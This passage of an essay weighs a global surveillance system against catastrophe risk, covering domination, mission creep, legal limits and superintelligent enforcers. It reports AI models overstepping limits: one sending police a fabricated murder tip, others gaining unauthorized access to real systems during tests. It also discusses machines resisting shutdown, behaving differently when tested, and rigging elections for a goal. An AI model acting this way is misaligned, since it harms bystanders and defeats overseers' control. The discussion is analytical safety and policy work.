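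Pettit imagines a slave whose master happens to be kind. The master could block any plan the slave made, but he never does, so the slave lives much as he pleases. Most people feel the slave is still not free. The master's mood could change tomorrow, so the slave has good reason to keep him happy. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to another person's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that person uses it.

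Sparrow turns the example against the God Machine, because the technique it uses to stop atrocities could also control people's motives generally. He concludes that in removing the freedom to fall, the machine removes people's freedom altogether. A similar argument applies to the panopticon:

1. People are unfree if somebody has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that power goes unused.
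2. Anyone who can intercept every attempted catastrophe can also intercept strikes, protests and private meetings.
3. A rule does not check the operators' power if they can break or rewrite it whenever they like.
4. The operators of a panopticon could break or rewrite the catastrophe-only limit unless somebody else could enforce it against them.
5. So unless somebody else can enforce the limit, people under the system are unfree, even if it never stops anything but catastrophes.

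Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two other philosophers of freedom, would reject the first premise. On their view, how free the slave is depends on how likely his master is to interfere, and a master who was certain never to interfere would not reduce the slave's freedom. Even on their view, there would be reason to worry about the operators of a surveillance system, because nobody can be certain who will run it in thirty years, but there would be less reason as the checks on them improved.

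The second premise depends on what the equipment can do. Some 300 stations around the world are designed to detect nuclear tests, and their data now also help to warn of tsunamis. Their use has spread beyond its first purpose, but nobody can use a seismometer to break a strike. A panopticon built to find one known weapon might be almost as harmless. Bostrom, however, wants protection against weapons nobody has thought of, so the software must be able to recognize almost anything people do with their hands. Software that general could also be used to catch the organizers of a strike.

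The best reply to Sparrow accepts Pettit's theory. On that theory, a state does not dominate citizens who control its power through laws, courts and elections. If so, Sparrow's conclusion is too strong for a machine under such controls, and the argument about the panopticon shows only that the machine's limit needs an enforcer.

A safeguard against wider use would be hard to find, because the panopticon would weaken a check that citizens have now. An oppressive government needs many people to carry out its orders, and some of them may refuse. East Germany had an informer for every 80 or 90 people. The panopticon might need only about 167,000 officers to review its alarms worldwide, or one for every 48,000 people. Far fewer people would be able to refuse, and there might be none if machines did the officers' work.

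### What the design leaves open

Bostrom's design does not limit the system to catastrophes. The net saving he predicts comes entirely from using the system against ordinary crime, so such a limit would eliminate it.

The cost of a system limited to catastrophes would create pressure to widen its remit from the start. The system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, so if eight people a year attempted a catastrophe and it stopped them all, each interception would cost about $140 billion. In a year without any attempts, it would make no arrests for the same money. If the system also stopped the world's roughly 400,000 annual murders, the cost per attack prevented would fall to about $2.8 million. American regulators value a life saved by a safety rule at more than $10 million, so a finance minister who wanted to widen the remit would have a strong cost-benefit case.

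The supervisors and software that check the officers might catch one who spied on a former girlfriend, but they would not stop a government from changing the officers' instructions.

Bostrom also acknowledges that his argument from the vulnerable world hypothesis does not require a legitimate government. He writes that it would in theory be enough for one dominant superpower to impose a scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. He describes this as something that could stabilize the world, without endorsing it. But most people living under such a scheme could not vote for, sue or remove the government in charge, which would put them close to the position of Pettit's slave.

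### Building it early and leaving it off

Waiting for a black ball to appear before building the system would avoid these dangers, but Bostrom thinks a few days' warning would not leave enough time to build it. He also points out how slowly states act on dangers they all acknowledge. Both superpowers lived for decades with the risk of nuclear annihilation and achieved only limited disarmament. He therefore considers building the system early and keeping it on standby.

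Keeping a surveillance system on standby risks what Bostrom calls turnkey totalitarianism, because a government that wanted total control would already have the means. He quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in people's homes that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Even if the police scrupulously obeyed the law for years, Sanchez wrote, the system "would be difficult to dismantle", and it would be too powerful a tool if it ever reached people willing to misuse it out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment.

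Even on standby, the system would also have to be partly in use. People would need to be wearing the tags already, because distributing eight billion of them from warehouses would take far longer than the few days Bostrom allows. A wearer could not easily tell whether the camera was recording. Engineers would have to keep turning the software on to test it, because nobody could trust it to stop 99.99% of attacks on its first day if it had never been used on real people.

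Bostrom replies that building the system early might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because a careful project begun in calm times could pre-empt a more reckless one that a frightened government would otherwise start in a crisis. This argument has some merit. The United States enacted the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, only 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a law written with more time would probably have been better.

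But a crisis can also lead people to abandon rules they wrote in calm times, and the government would then have a surveillance system ready to use. Without a standby system, a would-be tyrant would need years to build one. Bostrom worries that this delay would make the system too late to stop a black ball, but it would also give citizens time to resist.

The danger of a standby system depends on what it controls. The power to halt advanced AI development, which Barnett and Scher call an Off Switch, would also exist before anyone used it. They think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to have this power, even among people who do not yet want a halt. A government could abuse it to shut down data centres, which would be serious, but not to listen to private conversations. Even so, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of locking in bad conditions, such as a lasting authoritarian regime,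 as medium under their own favoured plan.

### How surveillance powers have spread

Some governments have used surveillance powers for purposes far from those they originally gave. In 2008, Poole Borough Council in England secretly followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. The council relied on a 2000 law that ministers had defended as a tool against terrorism and serious crime. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the council had acted unlawfully, and Parliament later required councils to get a magistrate's approval for such surveillance.

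The PATRIOT Act let American police search a home and tell the owner afterwards. Politicians presented the Act as a response to terrorism, but only 51 of the 11,129 requests concerning such searches in the year to September 2013 involved terrorism, and most involved drugs. The Act had never limited these searches to terrorism, so the police broke no limit by using them in other cases. The wording of a statute is therefore a better guide to how far a power can reach than what politicians say about it.

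Singapore is a closer parallel, because its system was built for an emergency and covered most of the population. In 2020 the government launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing programme for the coronavirus pandemic, and said it would use the data for nothing else. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, ministers disclosed that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime.

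Because of the outcry, the new law gave the police less power than they had claimed, but it still allowed more than the original promise had. A single murder had been enough to break that promise, and a catastrophe-only limit would face the same pressure every day.

AI has made this kind of spread easier because software can now search records that nobody had time to read. Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that read number plates and let police search for a car's movements. According to *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), the United States had more than 100,000 of these cameras by November 2026. Techdirt, a technology blog hostile to the company, says Flock sold cameras first to private neighbourhoods and then to police forces, promising that they would catch car thieves, wanted felons and sex offenders.

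The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025. Hamid (2025), in *EFF's Investigations Expose Flock Safety's Surveillance Abuses*, reports that hundreds of these searches concerned political demonstrations. She also describes discriminatory searches for Romani people and surveillance of women seeking reproductive healthcare.

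The foundation campaigns against such systems, but its evidence comes from the agencies' own logs. Hundreds of searches out of 12 million is a tiny share, since even 999 would be fewer than one in 12,000. The true share could be larger, because the logs show only the reasons officers chose to enter. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* that Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has seen "hehehe" and "LOL" entered as reasons.

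Immigration enforcement shows how a limit can fail without anyone repealing it. Flock says it is the only major plate-reader company without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration agency ICE. But Stanley (2025) reports in *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* that a police department can share its camera data with departments across the country, and that in May 2025 local officers were found to be running national searches on ICE's behalf. He adds that in 2019 the ACLU had described ICE's use of a competitor's plate-reader system. Giaritelli (2026) reports in *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* that more than 2,300 police departments now assist ICE in some way, which can include sharing Flock data.

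Wilkins describes how officers easily got around software safeguards that were supposed to restrict searches for terms such as "immigration". Some people will welcome the arrests that followed, but the safeguards failed. A city could buy cameras to find stolen cars, want no part in deportations, and still have no reliable way to keep its data from being used for them.

The number of agencies made this failure likely. If each of 3,900 agencies had a 0.1% chance in a given year of employing someone willing to run a forbidden search, the chance that at least one did would be 98%. In June 2026 Techdirt reported that some cities had resorted to covering their cameras with bin bags. People under a panopticon could not cover their tags, because that would look suspicious.

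These cases come from campaigners, journalists and courts, who look for abuses. Powers that stayed within their limits attract little attention, so nobody can use the list to estimate how often surveillance spreads. The list does show that this can happen in democracies, within a few years and without a coup.

### What the law forbids now

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or an assessment of personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime using objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime.

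The ban would therefore cover only part of a panopticon. It might rule out a list of suspects that software compiled from people's personalities and habits, but probably not an alarm that went off when someone connected a battery to metal between two sheets of glass, because the alarm would respond to what the person was doing. The Act also exempts AI systems that governments use exclusively for national security, and any government would probably describe a defence against civilizational catastrophe as national security.

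The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed crimes that range from terrorism to drug trafficking and armed robbery. A court or independent authority must normally approve the use first, though in an emergency the police can start immediately and request approval within 24 hours. These restrictions are real, but legislators who wanted to ban the technology still allowed it for crimes far smaller than a catastrophe. A legislature that wanted to create a surveillance system would probably allow at least as many such uses.

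In the United States, a dispute in 2026 was about whether the maker of an AI system may limit how a government uses it for surveillance. In January the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*.

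The company's chief executive refused to give way. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of each person's life across a whole population.

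*Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* quotes a post by the department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, who wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance and was asking only to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Both sides said they did not want mass surveillance, but they disagreed about whether a contract could forbid something that the law allowed. If buying the records is lawful, a promise to do only what is lawful still allows it.

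The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company sued. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned the court on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

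The majority in September took seriously the defence secretary's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A government could make the same complaint about a surveillance system whose software refused to look for anything but catastrophes. The operators would see that refusal as a defect, even though it protects citizens, and in an emergency they might persuade a court to agree.

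A supplier's refusal is also a weak check if the government can use another supplier. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours of the penalty, according to ABC News. This shows that the department did not depend on one company, not that OpenAI agreed to mass surveillance. The department had a point about who should decide, since Americans elect their government but not Anthropic's executives. On Pettit's theory, citizens protected only by a company's refusal still depend on somebody's goodwill.

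### Requiring several parties to agree

Bostrom proposes limiting the system through structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information needed for the decision, with faces and names removed where possible. Cryptography can enforce the permission requirement. For example, engineers can split a key among five institutions so that nobody can open a recording unless enough of them contribute their shares.

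This avoids the weakness of the Flock network, where one willing officer in any of thousands of agencies was enough for abuse. But making abuse harder also makes honest use slower and less certain. Suppose five keyholders decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of approving an improper request and a 5% chance of failing to approve a proper one in time.

| Approvals needed | Improper requests that succeed | Proper requests that fail |
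|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.003% |

If the police have to stop 99.99% of attacks, no more than one proper request in 10,000 can fail. Only the weakest rule in the table meets that standard, and under it one improper request in twelve would succeed. Better keyholders would improve all these numbers, but making interception more reliable would still mean giving each keyholder less power to refuse a request.

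The assumption of independence is also optimistic. After a city had been destroyed, all five keyholders would be frightened at once, and a government that appointed them could replace the stubborn ones. Keyholders from rival countries would be harder to control, but they might withhold approval to gain some advantage. Bostrom lists other ways the scheme might fail. Someone could subvert a well-meant project while building it, flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation, and a system that worked perfectly could inspire copies elsewhere that lacked the same democratic safeguards.

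### Monitors that forget

Another proposal would replace the human officers with AI monitors. A monitor would watch a suspicious feed, report whether it showed a weapon, and then have its memory of the case wiped. This would prevent some familiar abuses. A monitor could not blackmail a wearer next year over an affair it no longer remembered, and it could not pass on gossip if its only possible outputs were "weapon" and "no weapon".

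Wiping the footage protects people only if nobody else keeps a copy. Outsiders would also need a way to confirm that the wipe had happened, which is difficult when the operators own the computers. Detecting a slow plot may require keeping records for months.

Even monitors that answer only "yes" or "no" can reveal a great deal to anyone who chooses the questions. Thirty-three well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one person among eight billion, because each answer can halve the number who remain. An operator could find the organizer of a protest this way even if the monitors kept no records. Limiting the monitors to short answers is a safeguard only if someone other than the operator sets the questions, publishes them and counts how often the monitors answer.

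### Lists, expiry dates and courts

An elected assembly could fix the questions the system is used to answer. Persson and Savulescu would have the God Machine, which controls people's minds, defend its own permanent lists of forbidden and protected acts. Permanent lists are quite ordinary without mind control. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that affect human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, and it relies on judges to enforce that ban.

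For a panopticon, the white list would be more useful than the black list. It could permanently bar the system from flagging voting, striking, worshipping, protesting and talking to journalists. The black list could not be permanent, because a new weapon might force the assembly to add to it overnight. A white list can also fail through interpretation. A government that wanted to stop a march would leave marches on the list and announce that some of the marchers were preparing an attack, based on recordings that only its own officers had seen.

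A sunset clause makes a power expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which guarantees a debate and a vote but not the result. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, the basis for the bulk collection of telephone records, was originally set to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended it repeatedly and let it lapse only in March 2020. Renewal would be even more likely for a panopticon if the black ball never went away, since no legislator would want to be responsible for letting the protection lapse.

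An expired law also leaves the cameras in place, so the system could still be used even if nobody had permission to use it. Building the expiry into the equipment, so that the tags stopped working unless several keyholders renewed them, would be safer. But attackers could then wait for the expiry date, and a government that controlled the factories could make new tags that didn't expire.

Courts can give reasons, order compensation and free people the police have wrongly arrested. They could not approve millions of reviews a day in advance, so they would have to inspect samples and hear complaints afterwards. Secrecy also weakens courts. The special court that kept renewing the telephone records programme normally heard only from the government. After Edward Snowden made the programme public, an ordinary appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorized it.

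People who do not know that the government is watching them may not get a court hearing. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers, journalists and activists could not sue because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications. People wearing a tag could easily prove that they were under surveillance, but would find it harder to show what the officers had been looking for.

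All these safeguards need people outside the system who can inspect it and whom its operators cannot ignore. Sparrow raised this difficulty about moral enhancement, arguing that before it would be wise to trust governments with such power, a society would need stronger democratic institutions, national and international regulation, and citizens able to resist demagogues. But a society with all of that might be able to deal with its dangers without the technology. This last point is weaker against a germ that one person could release, since good institutions do not stop a lone attacker. His argument still affects the order in which to build things, because a government that set up the cameras first and promised inspectors later would be asking people to rely on its goodwill in the meantime.

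## Does it matter if the enforcer is a superintelligence?

Human officers get bored, bear grudges and obey bad governments. Some writers have therefore proposed leaving interception to a machine, and a few want it to be a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. It might stop catastrophes more reliably than any police force and interfere less with innocent people, but it would also be much harder to overrule.

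### Three proposals

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, described the Sysop Scenario, named after the "system operator" who runs a computer network. A benevolent superintelligence would become the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do as they liked with the matter they controlled unless they tried to use it against somebody. Someone who tried to turn their share into a laser aimed at your house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he wanted to show that an all-powerful machine need not interfere in people's lives more than necessary to protect others.

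His reasoning resembles Bostrom's. If many superintelligences each ran their own community, one would eventually attack the rest, just as anyone who keeps turning over cards will reach the ace of spades. He also feared that the rulers of a community with perfect defences could torture their subjects and nobody outside could rescue them. His Sysop would prevent both, so its remit would go far beyond catastrophe and include stopping someone from abusing a single AI on a home computer.

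Yudkowsky thought the AI, not its programmers, should decide whether to have a Sysop. It would drop the idea if it found, for instance, that no single entity could be trusted with so much power. According to Goertzel's summary, he later suggested that a specialized AI should work out a set of values for humanity as a whole, which leaves open whether people would want a Sysop.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary guardian that would give people time to work out how to create a vastly superhuman AI safely. The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its work and help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and against doing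 anything that a strong majority of people opposed. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would permanently prevent the creation of a vastly superhuman AI.

The majority rule would protect most people from the Nanny, but not minorities. If 30% of humanity practised a religion and the other 70% did not mind seeing it banned, the rule would not stop the Nanny from banning it.

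Andrew Critch and David Krueger are more cautious in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They define an existential safety system as a somewhat autonomous organization of people, automated tools or both that exists mainly to protect the public from dangers on the scale of human extinction. They think some government agencies might already qualify. Three of their four examples only warn human authorities that some group may soon be able to build a destructive technology, that a hazardous invention is on the way, or that powerful states, companies or AI systems may be heading for a catastrophic conflict. The other helps to issue shutdown commands to dangerous automated systems, and none of the four arrests anyone.

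They describe the only systems here that come close to being limited to preventing catastrophes, but they still warn that a system able to monitor global safety would have great influence, which people could misuse. States would probably insist on sharing control of it, and if they couldn't agree how, perhaps nobody would build it.

### Where a machine would do better

A machine would not lose concentration during the decades an officer might spend waiting for a genuine alarm. A superintelligence might also be able to act later than any police force. Officers have to stop a plotter while he is still preparing, but a Sysop that controlled the matter in his flask could wait until he opened it and then stop the germ from spreading, much as Boër's God makes the gun jam. It would not have to infer his intentions from his purchases, and he could change his mind until the last second.

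The most powerful enforcer might therefore intrude least on an individual's freedom to do wrong. But its mistakes would be harder to catch. Copies of one AI tend to share a blind spot, whereas thousands of human officers make different mistakes. And if the AI stopped a man and reported that he had been about to cause a catastrophe, people might not understand its reasoning well enough to check it.

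A machine might also be less tempted to abuse its power. Yudkowsky argued that people evolved to abuse power because doing so helped their ancestors, and that a mind designed differently need not share the tendency. He made his case for giving an AI so much power "strictly contingent" on this claim. Goertzel similarly writes that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, not intelligence in general. They are probably right that a machine need not share the motives of corrupt officers, such as wanting to spy on a former girlfriend or advance a career.

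Its builders are human, though, and could give themselves a secret override. Goertzel replies that they would be afraid to, since anyone who suspected they had one might capture and torture them for the password. That is not very reassuring, because if the torture worked, the torturers would control the world. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is better.

### Keeping to a narrow rule

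People usually give an officer a rule, such as "stop anyone who is building a bomb". Designers might instead give a machine a goal, such as making catastrophe as unlikely as possible. That would be far more dangerous, because the goal wouldn't limit the machine to stopping people who were attempting a catastrophe. Suppose the machine calculated that one candidate's victory in an election would raise the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. That is 80,000 expected deaths, so the machine would have a reason to rig the election.

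An enforcer limited to preventing catastrophes would therefore need a rule about what it may do, and would have to follow that rule as the people who wrote it intended. The behavior of AI models in 2026 gives some evidence about how well they follow rules as intended.

On 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description", though the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything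 destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

The police system marked the tip as spam. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic counts the case among several that had minimal real-world impact. The same kind of failure could be serious in a global enforcer. Making up evidence about a crime is a different kind of error from misreading a picture, and a gap in a list of forbidden acts allowed the model to do it. A safer rule would list the few things the machine may do and forbid everything else.

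Other cases did more harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

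In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on its own operational security and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". Neither trait is a lust for power, so the diagnosis is consistent with what Yudkowsky and Goertzel say about machines. But it also suggests that a machine can be dangerous without corrupt motives, and a catastrophe-only enforcer would have one narrow task and enormous power.

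These models were not superintelligences, and the testers had asked them to hack, so the nine runs in 43 are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary work. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no further case as serious as its four. Those four amount to about one per 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. An enforcer that failed at that rate while handling one case per person per day would cause about 3,500 such incidents daily.

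People also have to notice a failure before they can correct it. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, so one break-in from January came to light only in August. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

### Would it let people switch it off?

Harris argues that a true God Machine would have to think for itself, so nobody could rely on it to follow the programme its makers wrote. He imagines a machine that persuades itself that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and then engineers all future children to be born without either. Such a machine could just as easily persuade itself that people couldn't manage without it, which would give it a reason not to let them switch it off.

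One reply is that a catastrophe-only enforcer would need much less moral judgment than the God Machine, because recognizing the release of a plague mostly requires biology. Goertzel offers another by asking what would make a machine abandon the goals its designers gave it. He thinks people who expect it to turn selfish are imagining it as human.

Goertzel's reply does not solve the off-switch problem, because a machine could resist shutdown while following its goals exactly. His Nanny has orders to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its work, and an off switch is such a technology. He does tell it to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals, but he concedes that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He begins and ends with "Oops" when he answers the question of what happens if people find a fatal flaw after starting it.

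Vladimir Nesov, commenting on a post by Althaus (2011), *LINK*, thought an AI Nanny would be even harder to build than a friendly superintelligence, because it raises the same difficulties and its designers also want it to grant a specific wish. Goertzel calls this sort of claim "wholly implausible", since the Nanny would not have to keep its goals intact while repeatedly redesigning itself. That does remove one hard problem, but a machine in charge of the world's robots would need the right goals from its first day, so much of the difficulty would remain.

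Critch and Krueger suggest making dangerous systems easy to shut down safely and letting any member of a diverse committee start the process. That would make it hard for the system's supporters to block a shutdown, but it would also make the protection fragile, because an attacker would need to bribe or threaten only one member. If the committee had 20 members, each with a 1% chance per year of stopping the machine for a bad reason, there would be an 18% chance each year that at least one of them did.

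They also point out that overseers must be able to discuss a system without its knowledge. A committee member who suspects a problem may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the machine could find out and prepare. Keeping such discussions secret would be especially hard with a machine built to watch everyone, since it would normally watch the committee too. Even a successful shutdown order might not be enough, because it is unclear what shutting down an AI means if it has already copied itself elsewhere.

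Testing the machine beforehand would offer only limited protection. Critch and Krueger think a machine that is unsure whether it is in a test might be more willing to obey a shutdown order. But if it could tell the difference, it might obey in the test and refuse afterwards. Human officers are much simpler to remove, because a government can dismiss them, and if it will not, some of them may resign.

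### Can a machine dominate anyone?

Sparrow applied Pettit's theory of domination to this question in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He argues that people living under a friendly superintelligence would be its pets, however kindly it treated them. Sparrow considers the reply that AI could carry out people's decisions instead of making its own. He answers that citizens are free under a government only if they can check it when its reasons fail to convince them. The ultimate check, he argues, is their ability to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

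A machine with no interests of its own might not be able to dominate anyone. Mountains can trap people in a valley without dominating them, because mountains do not decide who may leave. If the enforcer were like that, any domination would have to come from the people who controlled it. A builder with a secret override would dominate everyone through the machine. If he had destroyed the override and the machine followed a fixed, simple rule, nobody could use it to control others at will. People could still complain that he had made the choice for them, but they would be more like the people in the valley than like slaves.

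This changes if the machine has to use judgment. A judge with no personal stake in a trial still has power over the defendant, because the verdict depends on how the judge reads the evidence and the law. A machine that decides whether a flask holds a vaccine or a weapon has similar power over the scientist who owns the flask, whatever the machine's own interests. Discretion therefore matters more than self-interest. Since the main reason to use a superintelligence is its judgment, a machine good enough for the job would probably have enough discretion to dominate people.

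Sparrow also considers a machine designed to be incapable of wanting to harm people, and wonders whether it would count as an agent at all. In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Morgan Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. This is a good reply, but on Pettit's theory people would still be unfree, because they would have no control over the machine, even if it could only be friendly.

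Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that God does not exist, because nobody could overthrow God either. Anyone who would welcome a good God must therefore reject part of the argument. Luck adds that Pettit himself once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain a state free of domination.

The comparison challenges religious believers who accept Sparrow's argument, but others can agree that they would rather not have such a God. It is also less helpful to anyone who wants to build the machine, because people would have to choose the machine's goals, might get them wrong, and would impose the result on everybody else. God, as Luck defines him for this purpose, is at least as good as the friendliest AI, and nobody chose his goals.

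### Humanity's freedom to fall

Even if a catastrophe-only enforcer left each person nearly all their choices, humanity as a whole might lose the choice of whether to destroy itself, which hardly any individual has ever had. For decades the United States and the Soviet Union could have destroyed each other, and they did not, partly through luck and partly through human effort. If a machine made ruin impossible, people would no longer be responsible for their own survival.

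This collective version of the objection gives no reason to let a lone attacker act. If one man released a germ that killed billions, he would have chosen for everyone else, so humanity would not have chosen to fall. Stopping him protects humanity's power to decide its own future, just as stopping one shareholder from burning down a factory protects the other shareholders' right to decide whether to close it. The objection is therefore no reason to leave the apocalyptic residual alone.

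This objection has more force against a machine that overrules governments, such as Goertzel's Nanny, which would block their research. Even then, the loss may not fall on humanity as a whole. A nuclear war between two states would kill people in many others who had no vote on it. If a machine took away the power to start such a war, those two states would lose a freedom, but most of the world would be freer to plan its future.

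The loss of responsibility is harder to dismiss. If the machine never had to act, people would still deserve credit for keeping the peace, just as Jones remains responsible in Frankfurt's story. But they might stop taking care if they knew the machine would catch every fatal mistake. Critch and Krueger list human enfeeblement among the social conditions that could make AI more dangerous.

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. But children grow up partly by taking on more responsibility, and people under his Nanny would have no responsibility for avoiding disaster for two centuries, or about eight generations. They might learn a lot of science but little about restraint. Afterwards, the Nanny would hand power to a more intelligent AI rather than to the people it had looked after.

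Defenders of a superintelligent enforcer could compare it to a constitution. A people that forbids future majorities from abolishing elections is still governing itself. Humanity could likewise bind itself never to destroy civilization, and choosing to build the enforcer would be one way of taking responsibility for its own survival.

The comparison to a people adopting a constitution holds only if the people bind themselves. Goertzel allows that one party might install the Nanny "without asking everybody else's permission", and Yudkowsky leaves the decision about a Sysop to the AI, so neither case fits the comparison well.

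A constitution also lasts only while enough judges, soldiers and voters keep obeying it. A later generation can amend it or, if it permits no amendment, overthrow it, so each generation shares responsibility for keeping it. A machine that enforced its own rule would not need anyone's loyalty, so it could hold people to a decision their great-grandparents had made even if everyone alive wanted to reverse it.

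Designers could make the machine more like a constitution by giving humanity a slow way to end its rule. Suppose it had to shut down if governments representing three-quarters of the world's people voted for this twice, five years apart. No lone attacker could meet that condition, but humanity could. Humanity would therefore keep its collective freedom to fall, but individuals would lose the power to cause a catastrophe. However, voters might be deceived, and attackers could strike once the machine was off. The machine would also have to obey the second vote, and nobody could be sure that it would until most of humanity wanted it shut down.

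## How can the risk of tyranny be weighed against the risk of catastrophe?

Safeguards could make it less likely that a surveillance system would turn into a tyranny, but nobody can promise that they would always hold. Anyone who wants to build the system therefore has to compare two dangers. On a simple break-even test, it is worth having only if

*c* × *r* > *t* × *b* + *L*

where:

- *c* is the chance of a civilizational catastrophe without the system
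- *r* is the share of that chance the system would remove
- *t* is the chance of a lasting tyranny that it would add
- *b* is how bad the tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe
- *L* is the liberty people would certainly lose, even if the system never went wrong

The two chances have to cover the same period, such as the next century. *L*, like everything else, is measured in percentage points of catastrophe risk, so an *L* of 3 means people would find life under the cameras as bad as a 3% chance of catastrophe.

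Suppose *c* is 10% and *r* is 0.8, so the system removes 8 points of risk. If *t* is 5% and *b* is 1, the added risk of tyranny counts as 5 points against the system, which passes only if *L* is less than 3. If *b* is 2, the added risk counts as 10 points, and the system fails even if people lose no liberty. In the table, one quantity changes at a time.

| What changes | Catastrophe risk removed | Cost of added tyranny risk | Left for *L* |
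|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| The tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| The chance of catastrophe is only 5% | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| The system removes only half the risk | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The added chance of tyranny is only 1% | 8 | 1 | 7 |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of the five quantities, and *b* and *L* depend partly on what people value. Bostrom describes the same tradeoff without numbers when he writes that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection.

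### How much risk would the system remove?

The value of *c* should be the chance of catastrophe that would remain after governments had tried narrower measures, such as controls on laboratories. If that chance were 2%, the system would reduce it by only 1.6 percentage points, and a 5% chance of an equally bad tyranny would add about three times as much risk as the system removed.

In an essay on the case for tyranny, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) gives a reason to expect the risk of catastrophe to grow. He argues that almost any technology that can do something great can also do something horrible. A knife that cuts broccoli easily also cuts flesh, and an AI that can work out how to save lives can also work out how to destroy them. This is less true of protective inventions such as better air filters, which are hard to use for mass destruction.

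*r* is easy to overestimate. If 100 people each try to end civilization and the system stops 99% of attempts, civilization has a 37% chance of surviving them all. Without the system, those attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, so *r* is about 0.37, not 0.99. With *c* at 10%, the system would then remove 3.7 points of risk, which is less than the 5 points that the risk of tyranny adds.

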